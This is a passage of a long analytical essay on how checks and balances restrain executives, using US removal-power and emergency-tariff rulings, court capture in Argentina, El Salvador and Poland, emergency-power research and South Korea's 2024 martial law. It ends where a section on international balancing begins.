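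Officials came closer to open defiance in March 2025, when they flew Venezuelan detainees to El Salvador after Judge James Boasberg ordered them to stop the transfers. He found probable cause that they had committed criminal contempt. An appeals panel threw out his finding in August, though six of the full court's eleven judges later indicated they thought the panel was wrong.

Vanberg's reasoning explains the appeal of these methods. Voters can easily understand a president's open refusal to obey, but few will follow a dispute about the meaning of "facilitate", so the dispute does him less political harm. Delay can also succeed completely when the government is doing something a court cannot undo. Jouvenal (2026), in *Trump keeps losing in court*, describes government lawyers who said they would notify a judge before starting work on a Washington golf course, then gave notice abruptly while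 crews bulldozed 400 trees over a holiday weekend.

The Supreme Court has made it easier for the government to keep enforcing a policy after losing in court. Until June 2025, a single district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, the justices held by six to three that such nationwide injunctions probably exceed judges' powers, and that an order should protect only the people who sued. Groups can still sue as a class, but the government may contest who belongs to it. When a California judge rejected a policy of detaining immigrants without bond hearings, a Justice Department official insisted that the ruling was not binding, and detainees elsewhere still could not get hearings. An appeals court later held that the judge had probably exceeded her authority by requiring hearings nationwide.

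The limit has a reasonable defence, since one judge among more than six hundred can be wrong, and opponents of a policy could choose the court most likely to block it. But even after several courts have found a policy unlawful, the limit allows officials to keep applying it to anyone who has not sued.

The justices have also often ruled for Trump on requests for emergency orders. The former prosecutor James Zirin puts Trump's record at 24 wins in 32 cases by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Warns Supreme Court Will Face New Democratic House Check* (2026). The justices may have agreed with him, or they may have avoided fights they could lose, as Marshall did. The total doesn't show which, particularly since the justices often gave little explanation.

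### The birthright citizenship ruling

The Supreme Court did confront Trump over birthright citizenship. On his first day back in office, he ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. The order led to the *CASA* case. Opponents then brought a class action, and in June 2026 the Court ruled against him in *Trump v. Barbara*.

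The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Judge Scolds Him With SCOTUS Ruling* reports the vote as six to three, with two Trump appointees in the majority. The justices were more closely divided on the constitutional question. Talking Points Memo's *The Supreme Court Let Trump Do Pretty Much Everything He Wanted* counts four who did not think the Fourteenth Amendment makes everyone born on American soil a citizen, which implies that one of the six ruled against Trump on other grounds.

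Trump did not try to enforce the order anyway, but signed a narrower one on 6 August. The new order covered several groups, including the children of some foreign governments' employees and children born through commercial surrogacy or "birth tourism" (El Cronista, *Trump loses another court battle over U.S. citizenship*, 2026). After his defeat over tariffs in February, he had similarly imposed new ones under other laws.

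A government is entitled to try a narrower policy after losing a case, and the White House says its new order on birthright citizenship is consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling. Two district judges disagreed and blocked the order, one in Maryland in September and Christopher Cooper in Washington on 25 November. Cooper wrote that the president "cannot carve out new exceptions" for children the Constitution covers. Arab News' *Trump's newest order curtailing birthright citizenship is blocked by second judge* notes that the administration would have to get both decisions overturned to enforce the order.

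Neither order has taken away a child's citizenship so far, which is a success for courts that command no troops. But Trump risks little by trying again, because if he loses he is back where he started, while the families have to find lawyers and prove their case once more.

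## How the power to appoint and dismiss can turn a rival into a subordinate

Judge Christopher Cooper did not risk his job when he blocked Trump's second citizenship order. Barack Obama had nominated him, and no president can dismiss him. Rebecca Slaughter, one of five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had less security. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the dismissal.

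Madison wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the others' members. Yet the president nominates federal judges and the heads of agencies, some of whom will later have to decide whether to refuse him.

### How each power changes an official's incentives

Whoever appoints an official can choose someone already inclined to defer. A president who picks a judge with a long record of deferring to presidents has no need to threaten her later. But once she has the job, he has no further power over her, and she may not defer as he expected.

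An official who wants to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever will decide on her next term, and the reason grows stronger as the date approaches. Joanna Shepherd studied votes that American state supreme court judges cast in the late 1990s and found that judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them tended to favour that branch in lawsuits. The tendency largely disappeared among judges who had permanent tenure or could not serve another term.

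An official who can be dismissed at will may lose his post at any time, so the threat can affect any decision he makes. Madison understood that an official could also depend on whoever controls his reappointment. In 1789 he proposed that the comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims against the government, serve for a term of years unless the president removed him sooner. The comptroller would depend on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, which would have to consent to each new term.

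Life tenure removes the threat of dismissal and the need for reappointment, though a judge who hopes for a higher court still has a reason to please those who control promotion. It doesn't change how judges are selected, and it makes each appointment more valuable because the judge may serve for decades. The rate of vacancies limits how far one president can exploit the power to appoint. Dahl calculated that Supreme Court vacancies had historically occurred about once every 22 months. At that rate, a president would need about nine years to choose five of the nine justices.

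### The dispute over removal from 1788 to 1935

The Constitution sets out how officials are appointed, but impeachment is the only way of removing them that it describes. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 77* that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint". He presented this as an advantage because a new president could not dismiss the whole administration.

The First Congress took up the question in 1789, when it created a department of foreign affairs. Some members agreed with Hamilton. Others thought Congress could settle the matter by law as it liked. Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power and already belonged to the president. He wanted a "chain of dependence" in which junior officials answered to senior ones, senior ones to the president, and the president to the community. The House replaced a clause that seemed to grant the president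 the power with one that assumed he had it. In the Senate, Vice-President John Adams broke a tie.

This was consistent with what Madison had written in *Federalist 51*. He expected a secretary of foreign affairs to help the president do his job and defend his powers against Congress, not to restrain the president.

Lawyers call the outcome the Decision of 1789, and they still disagree about what Congress decided. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court in Slaughter's case, argues that if the Constitution gives the president the power of removal, Congress cannot limit it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies in dissent that the House debated whether the Senate shared in removals and never voted on whether Congress could restrict the president's reasons for removing someone. She seems right about the vote, but Roberts has better evidence about Madison, who said that the legislature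 had no right to "diminish or modify" the power.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose after President Woodrow Wilson dismissed a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote for a divided Court that the law was invalid because the president must be able to remove those who execute the laws for him.

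Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* limited the president's power to dismiss officials. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who called his own agency "an instrument of oppression", two years into a seven-year term. The justices unanimously held that Congress could protect commissioners because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The case also differed from *Myers* because the earlier law gave the Senate a share in the dismissal, while the FTC's law left the decision to the president and limited his reasons. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection.

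### The case for letting a president dismiss commissioners

Roberts relies heavily on accountability. Voters can punish one president but not a commissioner, and a president who cannot dismiss a commissioner can fairly say that her decisions are not his fault. Bryan made a similar complaint about divided power in 1787.

An agency protected from the president still faces political pressure from Congress, which controls its budget and can summon its members. A commissioner who need not fear the president may therefore pay more attention to a committee chairman. Roberts quotes a 2001 article that made this point, written by Elena Kagan when she was a law professor. Kagan is now a justice and joined the dissent. On this view, limiting removal to cause can itself be a form of encroachment, because it gives Congress influence over work that belongs to the executive.

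Roberts adds that if Congress may protect the FTC, nothing obvious would stop it from protecting the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department too.

### The case for protecting them

The Supreme Court justices thought in 1935 that an official can't be relied on to resist someone who can fire him at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates companies, makes binding rules and goes to court for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Justice Sotomayor argues that a president who controls the FTC can use it to do favours for his allies and to target his enemies.

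In her account, the president always had some power over commissioners. He could dismiss them for neglecting their duties, and their protection from removal only barred him from dismissing them because he disliked their decisions. He also chose the chair and influenced the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shares some of the dissenters' alarm. The commissions make rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, so a president who controls them gains substantial legislative and judicial power. Congress gave them that power by simple majorities, but it would probably have to override a veto to take it back. Gorsuch wants the courts to return these powers to Congress and to independent judges. Until that happens, the ruling adds to the accumulation of powers that Madison warned about in *Federalist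 47*.

Both sides describe the incentives accurately. They disagree about whether an official inside the executive should be able to resist the president at all. The rivals Madison had in mind were separate branches, and he wanted the executive to act as one. That supports Roberts's position when an official only carries out the law, but supports it less when one agency writes the rules, prosecutes under them and hears the case.

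### How long a president needs to take over a board

The FTC's staggered terms show how long for-cause removal can delay a president's control of the commission. The 1914 law gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, and later terms last seven. One term therefore expires in each of five successive years, and none in the following two. The table shows how this affects a president who takes office at each point in the cycle, if no commissioner resigns or dies.

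| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Third seat expires in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | Year 3 |
| 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | none | Year 3 |
| 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | none | none | Year 3 |
| 1 seat | 1 seat | none | none | 1 seat | Year 5 |
| 1 seat | none | none | 1 seat | 1 seat | Year 5 |
| none | none | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | Year 5 |
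| none | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | 1 seat | Year 4 |

The average is four years, a full presidential term. In three of the seven cases, the president must win re-election before he can fill a third seat.

The president may get a friendly majority sooner than this. No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, so if the board has three opponents and two allies, he gains a majority by replacing one opponent with an ally. In early 2025 the outgoing chair, a Democrat, followed custom and resigned, which left two Democrats and two Republicans.

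Removal at will eliminates the delay. By dismissing both Democrats, Trump turned an evenly split FTC into a board of two Republicans without having to fill a seat. The limit of three members per party still applied, but it does not require a president to appoint anyone from the other party. The FTC still had only two members when the Supreme Court ruled 15 months later.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump had dismissed dozens of officials from commissions whose members had protection similar to Slaughter's. He can now probably dismiss most such members at will, though the justices did not decide whether the same applies to lower-ranking officials and to specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

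### Why a Federal Reserve governor kept her post

The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. Its board has seven governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only "for cause". One term expires every other January, so a president who relied only on expiring terms would need about seven years to fill four seats.

In August 2025 a housing official appointed by Trump accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Within half an hour Trump called on social media for her to resign, and five days later he announced that he had dismissed her. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices left in place an order that kept her in office while her lawsuit continued. The law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and Trump's post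 calling for her resignation provided none of these.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, went beyond procedure and held that "cause" must be substantial and show unfitness for the post. He also rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's judgement of cause. Otherwise, he reasoned, a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for dismissal, and a governor would know this "as he decided what to say and how to vote". The ruling does not settle whether Cook committed fraud, and Trump may try again to dismiss her if he gives her a proper chance to answer.

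Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, a Trump appointee, were in both majorities. They distinguished the Fed from the FTC by history. Like the Fed, the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control, and the president chose only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the exception for the Fed. He thinks the president may remove executive officers at will, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026).

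The historical distinction is weak if the concern is incentives. An FTC commissioner who can lose her job over a vote has the same reason to be careful as a central banker who can. The better argument for an exception is that presidents are especially tempted to lower interest rates before an election and leave the resulting inflation for later. But that argument is about which decisions need protection, the kind of judgement Sotomayor wanted to leave to Congress.

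### How governments captured courts in Argentina, El Salvador and Poland

Argentina's constitution promised Supreme Court justices tenure for life, but new governments often replaced them. The military removed the whole court in 1976, and the elected government that took over in 1983 chose a new one. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke examined more than 7,500 individual decisions by the justices between 1976 and 1995. She found that justices ruled against weak governments significantly more often as those governments neared their end, under both dictatorship and democracy. She infers that insecure judges were trying to protect themselves from the next government by turning against the present one.

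Helmke's finding suggests that the power to dismiss judges secures their obedience only while they expect the ruler to stay in office. They therefore resist late, when he is already losing power and their resistance is less needed. Helmke could not observe the judges' motives, and they may rule against a failing government because it brings weaker cases, but the pattern remained when she accounted for several other explanations.

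Argentina also shows how to get round life tenure without dismissing anyone. In 1990 President Carlos Menem's supporters in Congress enlarged the court from five justices to nine. After two sitting justices resigned, he could choose six of the nine.

El Salvador had both staggered terms and a supermajority rule. Its 15 Supreme Court judges served nine-year terms, with a third of the seats falling vacant every three years, and the legislature needed a two-thirds vote to appoint or remove a judge. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies won more than two-thirds of the seats. When the new legislature first met, on 1 May, 64 of its 84 members voted to dismiss all five judges of the court's constitutional chamber, which had ruled against Bukele's pandemic measures. They installed replacements that night. By the end of June the legislature had filled ten of the court's 15 seats, twice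 as many as normal turnover would have allowed. In September the new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, and he won re-election in 2024.

Poland's struggle over its courts began with appointments to the Constitutional Tribunal. The lower house of parliament elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for single nine-year terms. In October 2015 a majority that was about to lose an election chose five judges, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new majority, led by his allies in the Law and Justice party, then chose five others, whom he swore in. The Tribunal held that three of the original choices were valid, but those three never took their seats. By the time Law and Justice lost power in 2023, its majorities had chosen all 15 judges.

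The same party also targeted Poland's separate Supreme Court with a law that lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 65 in 2018. The law affected 27 of the 72 sitting judges. They had not needed reappointment before, but now they could stay only with the president's permission.

These are well-known cases of capture, so they show how capture happens but not how often. A broader comparison by James Melton and Tom Ginsburg supports the emphasis on appointment and removal. Of the constitutional protections they studied, only the rules on appointing and removing judges were associated with more independent courts in practice, mainly where a country had both.

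### Which safeguards help

Staggered terms prevent one election from deciding every appointment, but only if officials are protected from dismissal, as El Salvador and the FTC show. They are also weaker against a party that keeps winning. Poland's nine-year terms slowed Law and Justice, but the party still filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its appointees during its eight years in power.

Requiring a supermajority for appointments normally forces the governing party to find candidates its opponents can accept. The requirement fails when one party wins a supermajority by itself, as happened in El Salvador and Hungary. It can also leave seats empty when the parties refuse to agree. It is of little use if a simple majority can repeal it, as in Germany, where the long-standing two-thirds rule for electing constitutional judges is still in an ordinary law.

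Dividing the power to appoint works best when the appointing bodies have different interests. In Italy, parliament, the president and the senior judges each choose five of the Constitutional Court's 15 members, so none of them can appoint a majority. The American Senate provides less of a check when the president's party controls it.

Limits on appointment and dismissal don't help if the government can change the number of seats. Congress can enlarge the Supreme Court by ordinary law, and in 1937 Roosevelt asked for up to six more justices after losing *Humphrey's Executor* and several larger cases. Although Democrats held more than three-quarters of its seats, the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send his bill back to committee. Public opposition and the Court's sudden willingness to uphold his programme helped defeat the bill. Still, many legislators refused to help a popular president of their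 own party capture another branch, as Madison would have hoped.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission acts. The effect would depend on the wording. Suppose a five-member board has three of the president's allies and two opponents. If the law requires four votes, he gains nothing by dismissing the opponents, because the remaining three cannot act. If it requires two-thirds of the members present, dismissing the opponents lets his allies meet the threshold by themselves. A fixed number also gives the Senate some leverage, since it can refuse to confirm replacements. But it doesn't restrain a president who wants the agency to do nothing. In January 2025 Trump dismissed one member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving it with two, one short of the number it needs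 to decide cases. It could not decide any for most of that year.

In October 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend its new retirement rules for Supreme Court judges, and parliament restored the judges to their posts before the end of the year. Each member state nominates one judge to the EU court, so the Polish government had chosen only one of its 28 members.

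## Whether checks hold in an emergency

A ruler who declares a state of emergency can get around other officials without replacing them, because the law temporarily gives him powers he normally lacks. About 90% of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). In 2017, 81% of those constitutions let the head of state declare the emergency, and only 56% required anyone else to approve it.

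### Why emergencies strain Madison's mechanism

An emergency can weaken both the means and the motive to resist that Madison relied on. Posner and Vermeule's point that Congress is slower than the president and knows less is strongest here. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session. Abraham Lincoln called up troops, blockaded Southern ports and let the army hold prisoners without a court hearing. By the time Congress met in July, it could only approve or reject a war already under way.

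Congress also had to rely on the executive for information in August 1964, when Lyndon Johnson's administration reported that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2 to authorise force. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but legislators had no quick way to check.

Resistance can also look disloyal. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Representative Barbara Lee cast the only vote in either chamber against authorising force, and received death threats. Judges feel the same pressure. The Supreme Court condemned military trials of civilians in 1866, after the Civil War had ended, but in 1944, during the Second World War, it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

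These pressures usually ease as fear fades and information leaks out. A legislature that has to vote again after two months can therefore refuse more easily than one that votes only at the start.

### Theories of emergency rule

In a crisis, the senate of the Roman Republic could ask a consul to name a dictator, who held exceptional powers for at most six months. The political scientist Clinton Rossiter used Rome as a model in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He thought democracies sometimes had to concentrate power to survive, and could do so safely if someone other than the emergency ruler made that decision and if neither the powers nor their effects became permanent.

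A fixed term on emergency power evidently works only while someone else is strong enough to enforce it. Roman dictators gave up the office on time for about three centuries, but Sulla, whose army had taken the city, became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, doubted that law could limit emergency rule at all. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. A constitution can list the grounds for an emergency, but someone has to judge whether the present danger qualifies and what it requires. If nobody can overrule that judgement, the rest of the constitution cannot bind the person who makes it.

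Events in Germany soon gave Schmitt's argument some support. The Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament revoke them by majority vote. When parliament revoked one in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued the measures. But Schmitt's conclusion follows only where one person has final authority. A constitution can let a president declare an emergency, an assembly end it and a court review it, and it can ban dissolving the assembly while the emergency lasts. Bjørnskov and Voigt find an explicit ban of this kind in 15% of emergency provisions in 2017, and in none adopted before 1950.

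In 2004 Ackerman proposed making each extension of an emergency harder to obtain. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, it would take 60% of legislators to extend it for two months, 70% for the next two, and 80% for every extension afterwards. In a chamber of 100, the number of opponents needed to end the emergency would fall from 41 to 31 and then to 21. A president would soon have to persuade legislators with no partisan reason to help him. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with a motive to object would see the evidence.

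A drawback of his rule is that 21 legislators could demand favours before agreeing to extend a state of emergency, even when the emergency is real. The rule also assumes that the legislature can meet. In March 2020 Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that parliament could not assemble. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) note in *This time is different?* that parliament therefore did not confirm the state of emergency as the constitution required.

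### How governments use emergency powers

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested whether such rules affect what governments do. They score each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the executive can declare an emergency, and separately on how much power it then gains to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the press.

The rules for declaring an emergency have some effect. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters where the constitution makes declaring one easy, but they find no such effect for political turmoil. Turmoil is the more worrying case because a leader can help create or exaggerate it. Governments also break the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, written with Mahdi Khesali, Bjørnskov and Voigt identify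 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful and find that autocracies violate their constitutions more often than democracies do.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found in *Emergencies* that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, although the usual argument for such powers is that they save lives. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and adjusted for the number of people affected, income, population and type of government. Their main estimate implies that adding one of the three kinds of power is associated with about 31% more deaths.

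They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power, but one of their results makes this doubtful. The link between emergency powers and deaths was not significantly stronger when the government had declared an emergency, and a president can hardly misuse emergency powers he has not invoked. The estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so misuse remains possible, but some other feature of these countries may explain the deaths.

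Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. They found that repression rose substantially after governments declared an emergency, and that countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks, though governments that expect more attacks may be the ones that keep emergencies going. Governments also declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they thought voters disliked emergencies. Madison's primary control, dependence on the people, therefore has some effect even here.

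Covid-19 allowed a better comparison, because almost every government faced the same danger within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared emergencies over it. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude in *This time is different?* that political incentives largely explain which governments did so, and that many used the pandemic as an excuse to restrict the press. They also found that governments with strong decree powers used those powers instead of declaring an emergency. Studies that count only formal declarations miss such cases. Argentina's president, for example, issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute similarly describes presidential orders in India in 2018 and 2019 that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

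### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk were normally 4% a year, it would be 7% during an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

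A gap of this size could appear even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose democracy erodes in 20% of the years when a leader is trying to dismantle it and in 2% of other years, with or without an emergency. Suppose also that such leaders hold office in 26% of emergency years and 10% of other years. Democracy would then erode in 6.7% of emergency years and 3.8% of other years, so erosion would be about 75% more common in emergency years. In the 2019 version of their paper, Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse.

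Turkey's democracy had been declining for years before officers attempted a coup in July 2016. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt recount in *State of Emergency* that under it he held thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to strengthen his office. He would probably have sought these powers anyway, but they would have been much harder to get without an emergency.

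*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) finds that states where democracy was in decline were more likely to give formal notice that they were suspending human rights obligations. But these notices had a mitigating effect, so a government may be more restrained when it publicly declares a suspension than when it acts without declaring one.

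A crisis can also harm democracy without emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage by building up the state's means of repression and encouraging populist politics than it does through emergency powers. Orbán did not need emergency powers to remove most of the limits on his government after 2010.

Emergencies seem to be dangerous more because they give an opportunity to leaders who already want to escape their limits than because they create that ambition. The size of the opportunity still matters. *State of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, finds that countries take longer to return to normal where a declaration gives the executive more power.

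### How American emergencies became hard to end

The United States Constitution has very few emergency provisions, so presidents rely on laws passed by Congress. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare a national emergency and use powers granted by more than a hundred other laws. The act does not define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it without Congress's approval.

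The National Emergencies Act originally let a majority of each chamber of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the House alone had voted to reverse an official decision that let him remain. The justices held by seven to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply. The ruling enforced the written separation of powers but made it much harder for Congress to check the president.

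| Rule | How the emergency ends | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | Both chambers pass a resolution | 218 of 435 in the House and 51 of 100 in the Senate |
| Since 1985, if the president objects | Both chambers override his veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
| Ackerman's rule in its final stage, applied to each chamber | Either chamber fails to renew it | 88 in the House or 21 in the Senate |

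A president can keep an emergency going with 146 votes in the House or 34 in the Senate. Under Ackerman's rule, he would eventually need 348 votes in the House and 80 in the Senate.

Donald Trump tested the American rule in 2019. He had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and after a 35-day government shutdown it approved $1.375 billion for barriers. On 15 February he declared an emergency to take more from the military construction budget. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed on 14 March by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Under the 1976 rule, the Senate's vote would have ended the emergency after 27 days. Trump vetoed the resolution, and 248 House members voted to override him, 38 short of two-thirds of those voting. A second attempt to end the emergency failed that autumn, and it lasted until Joe Biden ended it on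 his first day in office.

Some Republicans may have voted to end the emergency because they knew a veto would keep it in place. But the resolution would have failed only if nine of the 12 Republican senators who backed it had switched sides, so it might well have passed even if it had been binding. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, written that March, Lührmann and Rooney took the resistance as a sign that American democracy was still much more robust than Turkey's, but warned of real risks.

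Congress could reverse the default so that emergencies lapse unless it approves them. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed this in 2019, with a 30-day limit for approval, but Congress did not pass his bill. Any president who values the present law has reason to veto such a change.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump used emergency declarations to tax imports. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which gives presidents economic powers to deal with foreign threats. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the act applies only after a declaration under the National Emergencies Act, and that it lets the president "regulate" imports but does not specifically mention tariffs. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then set tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. The rate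 on most Chinese goods reached 145% for a time.

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax, and quoted Madison's remark in *Federalist 48* that the legislature alone has "access to the pockets of the people". The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the legality of the tariffs depended on the statute.

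Roberts gave several reasons for reading IEEPA narrowly. Congress names tariffs or duties when it delegates the power to impose them, and usually limits their size or duration. The government could find no other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. No earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs in the almost fifty years since it was passed.

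The majority disagreed about method. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which an executive who claims that Congress granted an extraordinary power must show that it clearly did so. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. Kavanaugh argued that a power to block imports entirely should include the milder step of taxing them, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts replied that tariffs differ in kind because they raise revenue from Americans.

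Gorsuch warned, as he later did in Slaughter's case, that a president can veto any attempt by Congress to take a power back. Discussing the 1985 rule, Roberts noted that on the government's view, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the tariffs.

The ruling limits what a president can do after declaring an emergency, but it still lets him decide when to declare one. The government argued that courts cannot review whether an emergency exists, and the justices did not need to decide that question. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Judicial review was also slow, and importers had been paying some of the tariffs for more than a year by the time of the decision.

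Trump responded the same day with an executive order ending the tariffs that rested on IEEPA, according to the law firm memo *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. He also announced a 10% tariff on most imports under a 1974 trade law, which caps such tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. He could replace much of what he had lost, but the new tariff would expire if Congress did nothing, whereas congressional inaction had left the IEEPA tariffs in place.

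### Martial law in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024. Opposition parties, which held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, had cut his budget and moved to impeach many of his officials. He accused them of paralysing the state and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under army control.

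South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Soldiers broke windows and entered the building while staff barricaded the corridors with furniture. At about 1 am, 190 members, including 18 from President Yoon's own People Power Party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon formally lifted the order before dawn, about six hours after announcing it.

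Removing him took longer because impeachment requires two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. On 7 December almost all of his party boycotted the vote, so only 195 members took part and it failed. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, including at least 12 from his party.

The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove Yoon, which required six votes. Three of its nine seats were vacant. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was acting as president and refused to fill them, so the Assembly impeached him as well. The next acting president appointed two judges. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges, including one whom Yoon had chosen, voted to remove him. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, won the election that followed in June.

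Yoon's security service blocked a first attempt to arrest him in January 2025, but investigators arrested him twelve days later. In January 2026 a court sentenced him to five years in prison on charges that included obstructing his arrest. On 19 February a Seoul court found him guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, though prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. He appealed.

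Opposition control of the Assembly explains much of the result. Ending martial law required 151 votes, and 172 of the 190 members who voted were from outside Yoon's party, so his opponents could have done it alone. This is what the party account predicts under divided government. Opposition control also helps explain why he declared martial law, since a president whose allies ran the Assembly would have had much less reason to send troops there. In that respect Linz was right about the danger of two elected rivals who cannot remove each other by ordinary means.

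But some of the resistance came from Yoon's own party. About 90% of opposition members and 17% of his party voted that night. At the same rates, the resolution would still have passed if his party had held as many as 161 seats. This estimate is rough, because his party's leader had publicly condemned martial law, and the leader of a party that controlled the Assembly might have stood by the president. The impeachment is better evidence of resistance across party lines, since it could not have succeeded without at least eight votes from Yoon's party.

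The constitution's voting rule also helped, because Yoon could not veto the resolution. An American president could have vetoed it and forced another vote while soldiers were in the building.

The Assembly could not have voted if the soldiers had cleared the chamber in time. A special forces commander testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out, which Yoon denied. Thousands of people had gathered outside, many of them old enough to remember the martial law of 1980, when troops killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. In its ruling, the Constitutional Court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders.

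## Whether rivalry restrains states that share no government

South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law by a vote because the constitution required the president to comply. Sovereign states have ambitions and armies, but no constitution assigns them powers or requires one to obey another, and no court or electorate has authority over them. Their history therefore gives some idea of what rivalry can do by itself. Scholars of international relations study how often weaker states balance, which means arming or allying against the strongest state to keep it from dominating.

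### From Hume to Walt

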